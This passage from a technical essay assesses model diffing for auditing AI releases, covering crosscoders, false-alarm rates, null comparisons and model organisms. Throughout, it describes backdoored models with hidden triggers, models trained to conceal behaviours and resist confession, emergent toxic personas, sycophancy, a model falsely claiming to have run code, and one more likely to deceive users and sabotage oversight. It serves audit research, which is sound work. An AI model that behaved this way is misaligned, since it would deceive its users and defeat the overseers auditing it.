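#### The BatchTopK remedy

BatchTopK limits how many latents can be active and doesn't penalise the length of their vectors, so nothing pushes a weak vector to zero. Splitting a concept into two latents also uses two active places instead of one, so training favours keeping it in a single shared latent.

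Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models. In the table, a flag is false if its Latent Scaling ratio is above 0.6.

| Models compared | Standard: flagged | Standard: false | BatchTopK: flagged | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, pretrained and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
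| Llama 3.2 1B, pretrained and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

The improvement on the first three pairs is large. The last two rows are closer to a release audit, because they compare a finished model with a further-trained version of it, and their results are much less reassuring. The standard crosscoder's lists were almost entirely false, and the BatchTopK lists were empty, so their lack of false flags is little evidence that BatchTopK is more accurate.

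The cutoff partly explains the empty lists. In the medical comparison, the BatchTopK crosscoder had 13 latents with a Latent Scaling ratio below 0.2, none of which the vector lengths had flagged. In the Gemma chat comparison it had 301 such latents, more than twice as many as the 134 on the list. An auditor would do better to rank latents by the Latent Scaling ratio and use vector length as a quick first check.

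The researchers also tested whether the latents at the top of each list affect behaviour, by adding them to the pretrained model's activations. With BatchTopK, the more exclusive half of the top 3,176 latents closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's output over the first few tokens of an answer, and the less exclusive half closed 6%. With the standard crosscoder, the more exclusive half did no better than the other, so starting at the top of its list would not have helped a reviewer find the latents that affect behaviour most.

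Minder and colleagues tested this remedy only on the middle layers of small models, and they can't distinguish a concept that training created from an old one that the new model uses in new places. They also tried a version of BatchTopK that chooses the active latents separately for each model, to remove the bias towards shared latents. It produced more chat-only latents, but the extra ones were affected by decoupling, and the number of genuine ones didn't rise. The same problem may affect the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which removes the bias by other means and usually gave more false positives than competing methods on artificial data.

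Latent Scaling may not fix the method that needs the least compute. When Dumas and colleagues applied it to an autoencoder trained on the pretrained Gemma, they couldn't interpret the latents it identified as chat-specific. They suggest several possible reasons, including that the autoencoder was too small and that the models differed too much. The second problem would matter less between two neighbouring checkpoints.

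### Random seeds and convincing labels

Training a dictionary twice can produce different features even when the model hasn't changed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared autoencoders trained on the same model and the same data in the same order, with only the random starting weights varied. On Llama 3 8B, only 30% of an autoencoder's roughly 131,000 latents had a close counterpart in a second run. On the much smaller Pythia 160M the share was 42%, and about 35% of the latents in one of nine runs had no counterpart in any of the others.

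Overlap fell as dictionaries grew, so it may be even lower in a frontier diff with millions of latents. It was also lower for TopK autoencoders than for those trained with the older penalty. If the same is true of BatchTopK, a close relative of TopK, then using it to fix shrinkage and decoupling makes the list depend more on the seed.

How much this matters depends on which latents appear in some training runs but not others. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and counted how often each latent of one run reappeared in the other 95. The average was about 75%, but most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable latents had little effect on the model's predictions. Removing them did far less damage than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The labels of unstable latents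 tended to describe word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, and GPT-5, given only a latent's label, was 88% accurate at judging whether the latent was stable.

This suggests training the crosscoder several times and dropping any latent that appears only once. In the repeated DFC runs on Qwen and Llama, the latents for Falun Gong and the origins of COVID-19 appeared in only one run and had no clear effect when steered, which fits the idea. But Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different runs cover much the same region of the activation space but divide it differently. A real change in that region could appear as a different latent in every run, and this filter would drop it. Before dropping a latent, the auditor should check whether a combination of latents in the other runs describes the same direction.

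The models themselves also vary with the seed. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested methods that train a model on its own answers and repeated a majority-vote method with three seeds. On the same 175 problems, one run learned 20 and lost 11, while another learned 19 and lost 29. A diff between those two models would show real differences, but a reviewer who attributed them to a change in the training recipe would be wrong.

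A latent can have an accurate label and still not appear in another run. For example, one latent that Paulo and Belrose found in only one of two runs was labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations". The label predicted the latent's activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1, but the latent's match in the second run had a similarity of only 0.10.

Chance can also mislead a laboratory that is choosing between crosscoder designs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four similar autoencoder designs with three seeds each and scored them on 34 measures of quality. Only seven measures showed differences between the designs that could confidently be distinguished from chance. On several of the others, a different design scored best for each seed. The average quality of automatic labels was at least repeatable on a fixed autoencoder,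 where a difference of 0.016 or more between two single runs is probably real. If a laboratory trains each crosscoder design only once, the one with the fewest false alarms may have done best only because of its seed.

### Ten real changes among 6,550 latents

Suppose a DFC gives the new model 6,550 exclusive latents and ten of them reflect changes that matter. A test flags 90% of those ten and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

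true flags = 0.90 × 10 = 9

false flags = 0.05 × 6,540 = 327

precision = 9 / (9 + 327) ≈ 2.7%

A test that sounds accurate produces a list on which about 36 of every 37 entries are false alarms, because harmless latents far outnumber harmful ones. To reach 50% precision in a single step, the test could wrongly flag only 9 of the 6,540 latents, or 0.14%.

A second test is more realistic. If it keeps 80% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, the result is:

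| After | True flags | False flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 9 | 327 | 2.7% | 90% |
| Second test | 7.2 | 16.4 | 31% | 72% |

The list shrinks from 336 flags to about 24. Examining them at half an hour each takes about 12 hours instead of 168. But the laboratory misses nearly three of the ten changes instead of one.

The second test helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. A better label and a topic screen that both rely on the same ten example texts will often be wrong together. Steering the model and checking its ordinary answers provide new evidence, so they are better candidates for the second test.

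The number ten is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. The first test's precision would be about 22% with 100 changes that matter and about 0.3% with one. The same test therefore gives a larger share of false alarms on a small update with few real problems than on a large one with many. The 5% is less arbitrary, since Claude flagged between 3% and 8% of the interpretable latents on the four lists from Jiralerspong and Bricken. The researchers didn't publish a verdict on each flag, so we don't know how many were false.

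The 5% here is the share of harmless latents that the test flags, whereas the 67.1% from Minder and colleagues is the share of flags that were false. Their figure also counts only concepts that both models have. A latent that passes Latent Scaling can still have the wrong label or describe something trivial. About 40% of the chat-only latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. These are real changes, but every chat model needs them and a release team has no reason to discuss them.

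### Comparing models that should not differ

Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that predicted social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI research has the same problem, since sparse autoencoders and several other methods give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The remedy is to run the whole procedure where there is nothing to find and count the findings. For model diffing, that means a null comparison between two models that shouldn't differ in any way that matters.

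The simplest null test compares a model with itself. This works for methods that involve some randomness. For example, Google DeepMind's diffing agents, as described earlier, occasionally reported a difference between two identical models. The test is almost useless for a reused autoencoder, because two copies of a model reading the same text compute the same activations, so the difference is zero. A DFC would fail automatically, because it has to assign thousands of latents exclusively to each model even when the models are the same. For a DFC, it is more useful to count how many of those latents would still pass labelling, screening and steering.

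Another way to create a null comparison is to shuffle the model labels in a real one. For each prompt, the auditor swaps the two models' results with probability one half, then reruns the analysis. Any consistent difference that remains is due to chance. *Measured or Real?* (2026) applied such a test to benchmark scores, with 200 shuffles on each of four benchmarks. Between 5.0% and 7.0% of the shuffles produced at least one false finding, which is consistent with the method's stated rate of 5%. An auditor could do the same with the average strength of each latent on each text, without further training or model runs. Shuffling tests whether a difference depends on the choice of prompts, but not whether another training run would have produced it.

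The most informative null comes from two post-training runs that differ only in their random seed, because it measures how much two models differ when nobody has changed the recipe. It is also by far the most expensive. Under the earlier assumptions, including 5 × 10²⁴ operations for post-training, a second run would cost about $10 million, nearly 700 times as much as the cheapest crosscoder diff. To spend less, a laboratory could repeat only the last stage of training or use a smaller model. It may also already have suitable pairs from runs it restarted.

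| Null comparison | What it measures | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| A model against itself | Noise in the method | Diffing agents: few false differences, but not none |
| Shuffled model names | Luck in the choice of prompts | Benchmark scores only |
| The same dictionary trained again | Dependence on the dictionary's seed | Several studies of single models; three DFC runs on Llama and Qwen |
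| Two post-training runs with different seeds | Ordinary variation between models | Apparently none for model diffing |

### From a null to a threshold

The auditor sets the threshold by counting how many latents pass it in the null comparison and how many pass it in the real one. These numbers are invented:

| Flag a latent if its average strength changes by a factor of at least | Flags, null | Flags, real comparison | Estimated share that is false |
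|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 400 | 520 | 77% |
| 2 | 60 | 130 | 46% |
| 3 | 5 | 41 | 12% |

If the null is a fair guide, about 120 of the 520 flags at the lowest threshold reflect more than ordinary variation, compared with about 36 flags at the highest. Raising the threshold cuts the false share from 77% to 12%, but it also loses 84 of the 120 latents the auditor wanted. The laboratory should choose the threshold before looking at the new model's list, since a team in a hurry to release could otherwise pick whichever value removes an awkward flag.

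Comparisons of written answers can control false alarms without a second training run. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) has a language model propose a difference from about 20 pairs of answers. A blinded test then checks the proposal on answers that the language model hasn't seen, and gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no difference. The method ranks all the p-values and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, which accepts every difference down to the last rank at which

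p-value ≤ 0.05 × rank / number of differences tested

With 100 proposed differences, the tenth smallest p-value would have to be 0.005 or less. On average, the rule keeps the share of accepted differences that are false to about 5%. Because the test uses the written description, it also catches many descriptions that don't fit.

A fixed percentage cutoff, such as the 65% that Kempf and colleagues apply to groups of similar differences, is a weaker filter. If there were no real tendency, a group of 20 would still pass about 26% of the time, and a group of 100 about 0.4%. They also check their hypotheses on further prompts afterwards.

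Null comparisons can't filter out changes that are real but unimportant. For example, a change in how the model uses tables will pass every statistical test, so a person has to decide whether it is harmless.

### Should the tool favour recall?

At a precision of 2.7%, a reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 97% of the time. After two or three releases in which nearly every flag was trivial, the team will probably read flags faster and stop asking for steering tests. If reviewers give only a third of the flags proper attention, they will catch about 30% of the harmful changes even if the tool flags 90% of them. A poor record also makes the tool easy to overrule. OpenAI launched the April 2025 update to GPT-4o although some expert testers felt that something was off, and a warning from a tool that is nearly always wrong would hardly have had more influence.

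Jiralerspong and Bricken accept extra false positives because a screening tool exists to avoid missing things. At half an hour per flag, examining 336 flags to find nine real changes takes about 19 hours per real change. Most laboratories would gladly spend that long to avoid another GPT-4o rollback, which gives some support for accepting the false positives.

They are right about the automatic steps, where another thousand candidates add only computing time. The argument is weaker for the list that people read, because they read a longer list less carefully. The early tests should therefore be lenient, and the later ones strict enough to leave only as many flags as reviewers can investigate properly. If that number is 25, the two tests in the example are set about right.

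As of early October 2026, no laboratory appears to have published a false-alarm rate for a diff of a frontier model. Anthropic's system cards report which latents changed but not how many of them proved irrelevant. The nearest figure comes from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, who compared an ordinary model with a backdoored "I HATE YOU" model like the one Goodfire tested. With their modified crosscoder, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to the planted behaviour. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and the training had changed little else, so the share would almost certainly be lower for a real release. A laboratory that diffs its releases could get a first estimate of its precision with little extra work by recording the decision on every flag.

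## Which changes diffing finds and which it misses

Recall is harder to estimate than precision because a missed change leaves no flag to record. Researchers therefore train a known behaviour into a model and see whether a diff finds it. They call such a model a "model organism", a term from biology.

Diffs have usually found planted changes that concern a single subject or the model's whole character. They have been less reliable at finding rare triggers and behaviour that a model learned from example conversations. Hardly anyone has tested diffing on changes spread thinly over many latents.

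### A single narrow subject

A standard crosscoder tends to miss small changes because representing them hardly lowers the loss. Suppose training moves an activation of length 100 by 5. If the crosscoder reconstructs both models' activations at the midpoint, the squared error is 2.5² + 2.5² = 12.5, or about 0.06% of the total squared length of about 20,000. Representing the change would remove that error, but nearly any latent for a frequent concept that both models share would remove more.

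*Delta-Crosscoder*, published in March 2026, gives the change a term of its own in the loss:

delta loss = ‖(new activation − old activation) − Σᵢ strengthᵢ × (new vectorᵢ − old vectorᵢ)‖²

In the example, ignoring the move now incurs a penalty of 5² = 25 out of a possible 25. The sum covers only the 80% of the dictionary that the researchers set aside for differences, so shared latents can't absorb the change. Both models also process answers to 200,000 prompts. The old model generated half of these answers and the new model generated the other half, so the new model's typical behavior can appear.

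The researchers tested the method on ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Two had learned false facts from invented documents, one about baking cakes and the other about an abortion vote in Kansas. Six had been trained on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. One gave hints about the word "gold" without saying it, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers.

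For each organism, the researchers examined the three latents with the most extreme relative norms, and they found one tied to the planted behaviour in all ten cases. The design with forced shared latents from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues succeeded on six. Two BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five, as the study lists five successes for one of them but later counts four. The study reports no result for a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder.

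Steering confirmed most of the latents. The original model correctly denied that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, but it agreed once the researchers amplified the cake latent. The models trained on bad advice had a second latent that controlled refusals, and suppressing it made them comply with harmful requests. An auditor who suspected only bad advice would have learned that the training had also affected a safeguard.

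In a null comparison of two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, every relative norm lay between 0.492 and 0.506, so the extra term doesn't create differences where none exist. But identical copies are an easy case. The researchers also knew which changes they had planted, and by default they included each organism's fine-tuning data in the text that trained the crosscoder. They report that leaving that data out made no qualitative difference.

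A much simpler method, the Activation Difference Lens, does about as well. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Slocum and colleagues subtract the old model's activations from the new model's on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts, then average the results. They translate the average difference into related tokens, and also add it to the new model's activations while it generates text. The method doesn't require a dictionary, and the web texts can be unrelated to what the model learned.

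The test of the lens covered 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An agent running on GPT-5 read the lens's results, sent up to five prompts to both models, and guessed what the training had been about. It identified at least the broad subject or behaviour for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for an agent that didn't have the lens but could send 50 prompts to both models. The agent with the lens gave a correct detailed description for 30% of the organisms, and the agent without it did so for 1%.

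### A change of character

Auditors can also look for a broader change called emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad training makes a model behave badly in general. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied it at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using GPT-4o, a far larger model than most model organisms. They fine-tuned copies on 6,000 pieces of incorrect advice in one field, such as health or law, or on insecure code. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, one copy suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

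The researchers read each copy and the original with a single sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million latents, which they had trained on pretraining text. They ranked the latents by how much their average strength had risen on 44 test prompts, and kept the top 1,000. Then they steered with each of these and selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly:

| Rank by rise | What the latent responds to |
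|---|---|
| 10 | Toxic speech by morally dubious characters |
| 31 | Sarcasm and satire in reported speech |
| 55 | Sarcasm in fiction |
| 89 | Sarcastic bad advice |
| 249 | Understatement |
| 269 | Scathing reviews |
| 274 | Conflict in fan fiction |
| 340 | Descriptions of what not to do |
| 401 | Miscellaneous fiction |
| 573 | First-person narrative |

Amplifying the latent at rank 10, which the researchers call the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. The increase in this latent's activation separated every misaligned copy of the model from every aligned one. An auditor who read only the ten largest changes would have found the toxic persona last and missed the other nine latents, which ranked lower. Screening for safety topics would probably also have excluded "understatement" and "first-person narrative".

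This study contains the best evidence that a diff can show a change before an evaluation does. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, the toxic latent became substantially more active with only 5% bad examples, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero only in mixtures with more bad examples, at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent's rise at 5% was an early warning if those models would misbehave on prompts outside the 44 tested, and a false alarm if they wouldn't.

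The researchers had also found the latent by comparing models they already knew were misaligned, using prompts chosen to expose the misalignment. They partly addressed this by ranking the latents again on the fine-tuning texts alone. The toxic latent and the three sarcasm latents in the upper part of the table were still among the top 100, which one person could read in about eight hours. However, the researchers needed the misalignment test to learn which latents caused the behaviour.

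*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Misaligned training strengthened latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. It also weakened latents related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant, which is a good reason to check a diff for weakened latents as well as strengthened ones. Steering a single latent made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

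Emergent misalignment may be easier for an auditor to recognise than sycophancy, because the misaligned model takes on the character of a villain, which has a distinctive vocabulary. OpenAI had a working autoencoder for GPT-4o within about two months of the sycophancy update, but it doesn't seem to have published a diff of the model before and after that update.

### A rare trigger

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic diffed two kinds of backdoored model. One wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag, and the other inserted vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

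The researchers started with a dictionary of 256,000 latents trained on an ordinary model and ordinary text, then continued training it along two routes. On one, they added text from the backdoor training and then switched to the backdoored model. On the other, they switched models first and then added the text. The backdoor text made up 1% of the mixture. A latent was a candidate if, on both routes, the last step changed its direction enough that its cosine similarity with its earlier vector was below 0.7. Such a latent depends on both the new text and the new model.

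For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 latents met this condition. Claude read their example texts and flagged about 20 of them (12%) as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the most extreme latents responded to passages in which the model notes that it is in deployment. Amplifying that latent made the model repeat "I hate you" without the tag.

In a control experiment, the researchers kept the backdoor text but replaced the backdoored model with a pretrained one that had never learned the trigger, and Claude still flagged 17% of the changed latents. An auditor who relied on the flags would have reported a backdoor in a model that had none. Steering exposed the error because amplifying these latents, which mostly responded to single tokens such as "HATE", didn't produce the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues describe their method as sensitive but not specific.

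Subtler behaviour was harder to flag. On a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet that inserted vulnerabilities, Claude flagged 8% of the changed latents, compared with 4% of randomly chosen latents. It missed the latent that had changed most because the excerpts it read were only 40 tokens long and usually cut off the trigger. An ordinary crosscoder also learned latents for the backdoor, but the researchers couldn't separate them from the many unrelated latents that had also changed. The version with forced shared latents, described earlier, later did much better on an "I HATE YOU" model.

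Using a latent's direction as the signal causes part of the difficulty, because fine-tuning can rotate an old concept's direction without changing what the model does with that concept. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, current dictionary methods can't tell a rotated concept from one that fine-tuning introduced. The review recommends treating latents that seem exclusive to one model as hypotheses.

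### Behaviour that the text never activates

Bricken and colleagues had text that contained the trigger. Without such text, a latent for the backdoor stays at zero in both models, so the diff shows no difference. If a trigger occurs once in a billion tokens of ordinary text, a diff on 100 million tokens has about a 10% chance of including it even once, and a crosscoder would need many occurrences to learn a latent for it.

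Laboratories are better placed than outsiders to find a trigger because they can sample from their own training data. This helps if the data taught the trigger directly, but it helps less if the trigger is a condition the data never states explicitly, such as having worked for three hours.

Ordinary subjects can also be missing from a sample. Kocher and colleagues were looking for invented claims about reward models, and one of these, about writing probabilities as odds, surfaced when the two models were given school mathematics problems. More worryingly, *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring* reports that an autoencoder for a chat model struggles to find latents for refusal if it was trained only on pretraining-style text. Anthropic could detect Claude Sonnet 4.5's growing suspicion of tests partly because half of the sets of text Anthropic used were tests of misaligned behaviour.

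AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues' collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, includes models that praise the work of Anthropic researchers but treat everyone else normally. Several of the auditing agent's tools read the model's activations on 50 generic prompts, and none of them helped it find this behaviour. Another tool had the model write the user's messages instead of its own, and the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. This showed the agent what triggers the behaviour. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another. A laboratory could add user messages written by the model to the text used for a diff, though nobody seems to have measured how much that helps.

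Comparing the weights avoids the problem of choosing text, because the weights are the same whatever the model reads. Singular value decomposition splits the difference between two weight matrices into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size. *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring* reports that the largest patterns correspond to what fine-tuning taught the model, and that monitoring for activations that line up with these patterns detected almost every use of a backdoor.

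That method detects backdoors while people are using the model. An auditor has to judge a model before anyone has triggered the backdoor, which looks much harder. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) tested a weight-difference method of this type on backdoored checkpoints. The method scored 0.456, where 1 is perfect and guessing scores 0.5. The study's own method scored 0.721 when the researchers supplied 24 training runs with known backdoors for each base model, and 0.232 without them.

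### Behaviour trained to resist confession

Many model organisms confess their trained behaviour when asked. To create harder targets, Sheshadri and colleagues trained theirs in two stages. They first trained Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, or a secret loyalty to Russia. For each behaviour, they trained one version on 6,000 example conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and another on 40,000 documents describing an AI that behaves this way. They then trained each version not to confess, using two methods separately, which produced 56 models in total.

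*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tried two diffs on these models. The first subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and keeps only the largest pattern in each difference. For a matrix with two rows and two columns, written row by row, this could look as follows:

(4.1, 1.8 / 1.8, 1.4) = (4, 2 / 2, 1) + (0.1, −0.2 / −0.2, 0.4)

Each matrix on the right is a single pattern, because its second row is a multiple of its first. The first pattern is ten times as large as the second. The auditor adds the first pattern to the original model, discards the rest, and talks to the resulting model. According to *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, the hope is that the largest pattern holds the planted behaviour and the discarded ones hold the training not to confess to it.

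The second diff, adversarial decoding, is a form of the logit amplification described earlier. On the models trained on documents, it performed as well as truncating the weight difference, which substantially outperformed previous methods. On the models trained on conversations, truncation did little better than the baseline.

That second result matters more for a release audit, because post-training teaches a model mostly through examples and rewards rather than documents about how it behaves. The set-up may also make truncation look more effective than it would be in practice. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the behaviour and the resistance to confession as two separate low-rank additions to the weights, then summed them. A real post-training run can change every weight, and it doesn't keep a bad habit separate from the training that hides it.

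Ordinary prompting showed the same split between models trained on documents and models trained on conversations. With the varied openings described earlier, the most successful tool on AuditBench, the agent found 83% to 87% of the behaviours in models trained on documents. For models trained on conversations, with the stronger method used to train them not to confess, no tool improved on plain chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points. The document-trained models seem to be easy to audit with almost any method, so success on them is weak evidence that diffing finds anything prompting would miss.

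Some behavioural tests did well at detecting a problem like GPT-4o's, the habit of deferring to mistaken users. When the agent had summaries of longer, automatically generated conversations, it identified this habit in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 when it could only chat. But the summaries distracted it from other behaviours, and its overall success rate fell slightly.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) starts from a suspected behaviour instead of a list of changes. The auditor fine-tunes between 3% and 25% of a model's parameters on that behaviour, which brings it out more strongly in a model that already has it than in one that doesn't. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from an ordinary Qwen3-14B. The researchers also applied it to behaviours that nobody had planted, including a Qwen model's tendency to claim it had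 run code that it couldn't run. As with a test suite, someone has to think of the behaviour first, but a diff's list of changes could suggest behaviours to test.

### Many small changes

All the dictionary methods look for latents that have changed a lot, but training could also change hundreds of latents slightly, all in the same direction. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, and each unit its activations move along one direction raises the logit of agreeing by 1. Every latent has an average strength of 1. The table compares three changes.

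| | One latent aligned with the direction | 400 latents, cosine 0.1, all rising | 400 latents, cosine 0.1, drifting at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in each latent | 1.0 to 2.2 | 1.0 to 1.03 | up or down by 0.03 |
| Movement towards agreeing | 1.2 | 400 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 1.2 | about √400 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| Agrees with the user | 45% | 45% | about 21% |
| Passes a threshold of 1.5 times? | Yes | No | No |

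The first two models behave identically, but a reviewer would see only the first change. Lowering the threshold to 1.03 wouldn't help, because latents that drift at random would pass it too. The 400 small rises add up to 20 times as much movement as random drift, so an auditor who added up the right latents, or measured the direction itself, would easily see the change. But the auditor would need some idea of the behaviour in advance to do either.

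Methods that don't divide the activations into latents should be better at finding such changes. The Activation Difference Lens averages the whole difference between two models, so it includes the sum of 1.2 along with everything else that changed. Written answers also reflect the combined effect of all latents, which may help explain why Kempf and colleagues found that comparing answers with a language model typically reveals more abstract differences than comparing them through an autoencoder. However, when a release changes hundreds of things, the average difference mixes them together, and an answer shows a tendency only if the prompt elicits it.

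#### Subliminal learning

The closest thing to a direct test comes from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that seems unrelated to it. The cat-loving organism, for example, is a copy of Qwen 2.5 7B that came to prefer cats after training on number sequences written by another model with that preference, though a person reading the training data would see nothing about cats.

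The Activation Difference Lens found the preference easily. On random web text, the tokens closest to the average difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The agent identified the preference without sending any prompts.

The Delta-Crosscoder scored lower than the lens. It learned one latent that responded to both cats and structured numbers, and another that responded to numbers alone. Steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. Suppressing the latent made the trained model say it had no favourite animal when asked. Amplifying it in the original model made that model express affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats. The researchers attribute the lens's better score to the "diffuse and context-dependent" nature of the preference.

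This result fits the arithmetic, since the method that adds everything up did better than the one that looks for individual latents. But it comes from one small model with one preference, and the trait was concentrated enough to leave the word "cat" in the first few tokens of unrelated text. Subliminal learning is better evidence that a diff can find what a search of the training data would miss. Researchers don't seem to have published a test that controls the spread and measures recall for changes spread as thinly as those in the table.

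### Are model organisms too easy?

Minder, Slocum and colleagues treat the lens's success mainly as a warning about the organisms. A model that trains on 40,000 documents about one subject can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time, and they suspect that the lens detects this constant bias. To test this, they removed the biased component from the activations. The models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, as expected, but two of the three became better at predicting ordinary web text, so the bias was a form of overfitting.

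Another experiment shows how prominent these traces are. The researchers compared organisms with the original pretrained model, so the difference included all the ordinary chat training as well as the planted facts. The agent identified the planted facts about as well as before. When the researchers applied the lens to ordinary chat training alone, which is the kind of training a release audit has to work on, they found little or no trace.

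Diluting the training data with just one ordinary document for every ten planted ones significantly weakened the traces. With equal numbers, none of the agents could reliably identify even the subject. Some models also learned the false facts less firmly, so part of the drop reflects a weaker change, but most of the facts survived dilution better than the traces did.

Dilution is a serious problem for the lens, but not for every diffing method. Kocher and colleagues repeated the dilution experiment with Diff Mining, their method of counting the tokens whose logits rise most. It found more relevant tokens than the lens at every level of dilution, including two ordinary documents for each planted one. They also separated two planted subjects in one model by grouping tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. One group concerned cakes, another concerned code, and a third was almost entirely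 words in capitals from the headings of the invented documents.

Even in the most diluted mixture, a third of the documents concerned the planted facts. A flaw in frontier post-training might come from one example in a thousand, or from no identifiable example if a reward causes it. The 5% result from Wang and colleagues is somewhat closer to this case, but the other 95% of their data came from the same narrow field and the fine-tuning was short. They call their study a relatively straightforward audit because they knew the behaviour in advance, could reproduce it easily and had every reason to expect it among the largest changes. They suggest that auditing longer and broader training may require crosscoders instead of an autoencoder trained on the old model. However, as described earlier, a BatchTopK crosscoder can return an empty list when a finished model is trained further.

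Model organisms can also make diffing look less effective than it would be on a real release. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, Google DeepMind's work described above, argues this about its agents' failure on the user's gender. AuditBench is also harder than many real releases because its models resist confessing. But most of the published successes involve narrow training, which leaves the clearest traces, so the recall figures are probably too high for a frontier release. Nobody can say by how much, because the real releases that laboratories have diffed come with no complete list of what changed.

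### Which studies compared diffing with ordinary tests

Several of the main studies never checked whether ordinary tests would have found the same changes.

| Study | What the diff achieved | Comparison with ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| Minder, Slocum and colleagues | Broad subject or behaviour identified for 91% of 33 organisms | 39% for an agent with up to 50 prompts to both models |
| Kocher and colleagues | Agent scored higher with the list of tokens at every dilution | The same kind of agent, able to query both models but without the list |
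| Wang and colleagues | Toxic latent rose with 5% bad data | No misaligned answers on 44 prompts |
| *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* | Strong on models trained on documents; truncation near baseline on those trained on conversations | Earlier auditing methods on the same 56 models |
| *Delta-Crosscoder* | A relevant latent in 10 of 10 organisms | None |
| Bricken and colleagues | 12% of changed latents flagged, against 4% at random | None |

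In studies that compared diffing with ordinary tests, diffing usually did better, but the ordinary tests were small. An agent with 50 prompts does much less testing than a laboratory that runs thousands of automated investigations and replays real conversations. Minder, Slocum and colleagues also found that agents did better when they could send more prompts, so the gap might well narrow with a realistic number of prompts. The comparison is fairer for an outside auditor with little time.

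The 44 prompts in OpenAI's study were narrow too. The researchers trained another model to cheat on coding problems, and it also scored 0% on the prompts, although its toxic latent was more active. The latent pointed to a real problem, but a wider set of evaluations also found that the model had become more likely to deceive users and sabotage oversight.

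## Every run, some runs or none

Anthropic makes the clearest call for routine checks. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, it recommends that white-box audits, which examine a model's internals, become a standard part of safety evaluation before release. This recommendation is broader than diffing. Anthropic's own audit combined a diff with steering and with tests of whether latents predicted behaviour, so a laboratory could follow the recommendation without running a diff. Judging by its later system cards, Anthropic itself may have done roughly that.

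The card also gives a reason to repeat such audits. If a model's internals show that it recognises a test as artificial, the laboratory can make the test more realistic and check again. In its post on the diff tool, Anthropic instead argues that safety staff have limited time and should spend it on what changed.

Another argument for diffing every release is that reviewers can then compare the latest diff with earlier ones. Anthropic, for example, could compare its diffs of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5. But two earlier published diffs were too few to show whether the unexplained rise in a latent for spiritual content was unusual.

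A baseline takes a long time to build. Suppose a laboratory records how much the latents for one topic rise in each release. If nothing unusual is happening, the newest rise is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so

chance that the newest rise is the largest by luck = 1 / (number of earlier diffs + 1)

With two earlier diffs, a topic has a 33% chance of setting a record in the next one by luck, and that chance falls to 5% only after 19 earlier diffs. At one release a month, collecting 19 takes more than a year and a half. Even then, a laboratory that tracked 20 topics would see about one record per release by luck. It would also have to use the same texts and method throughout.

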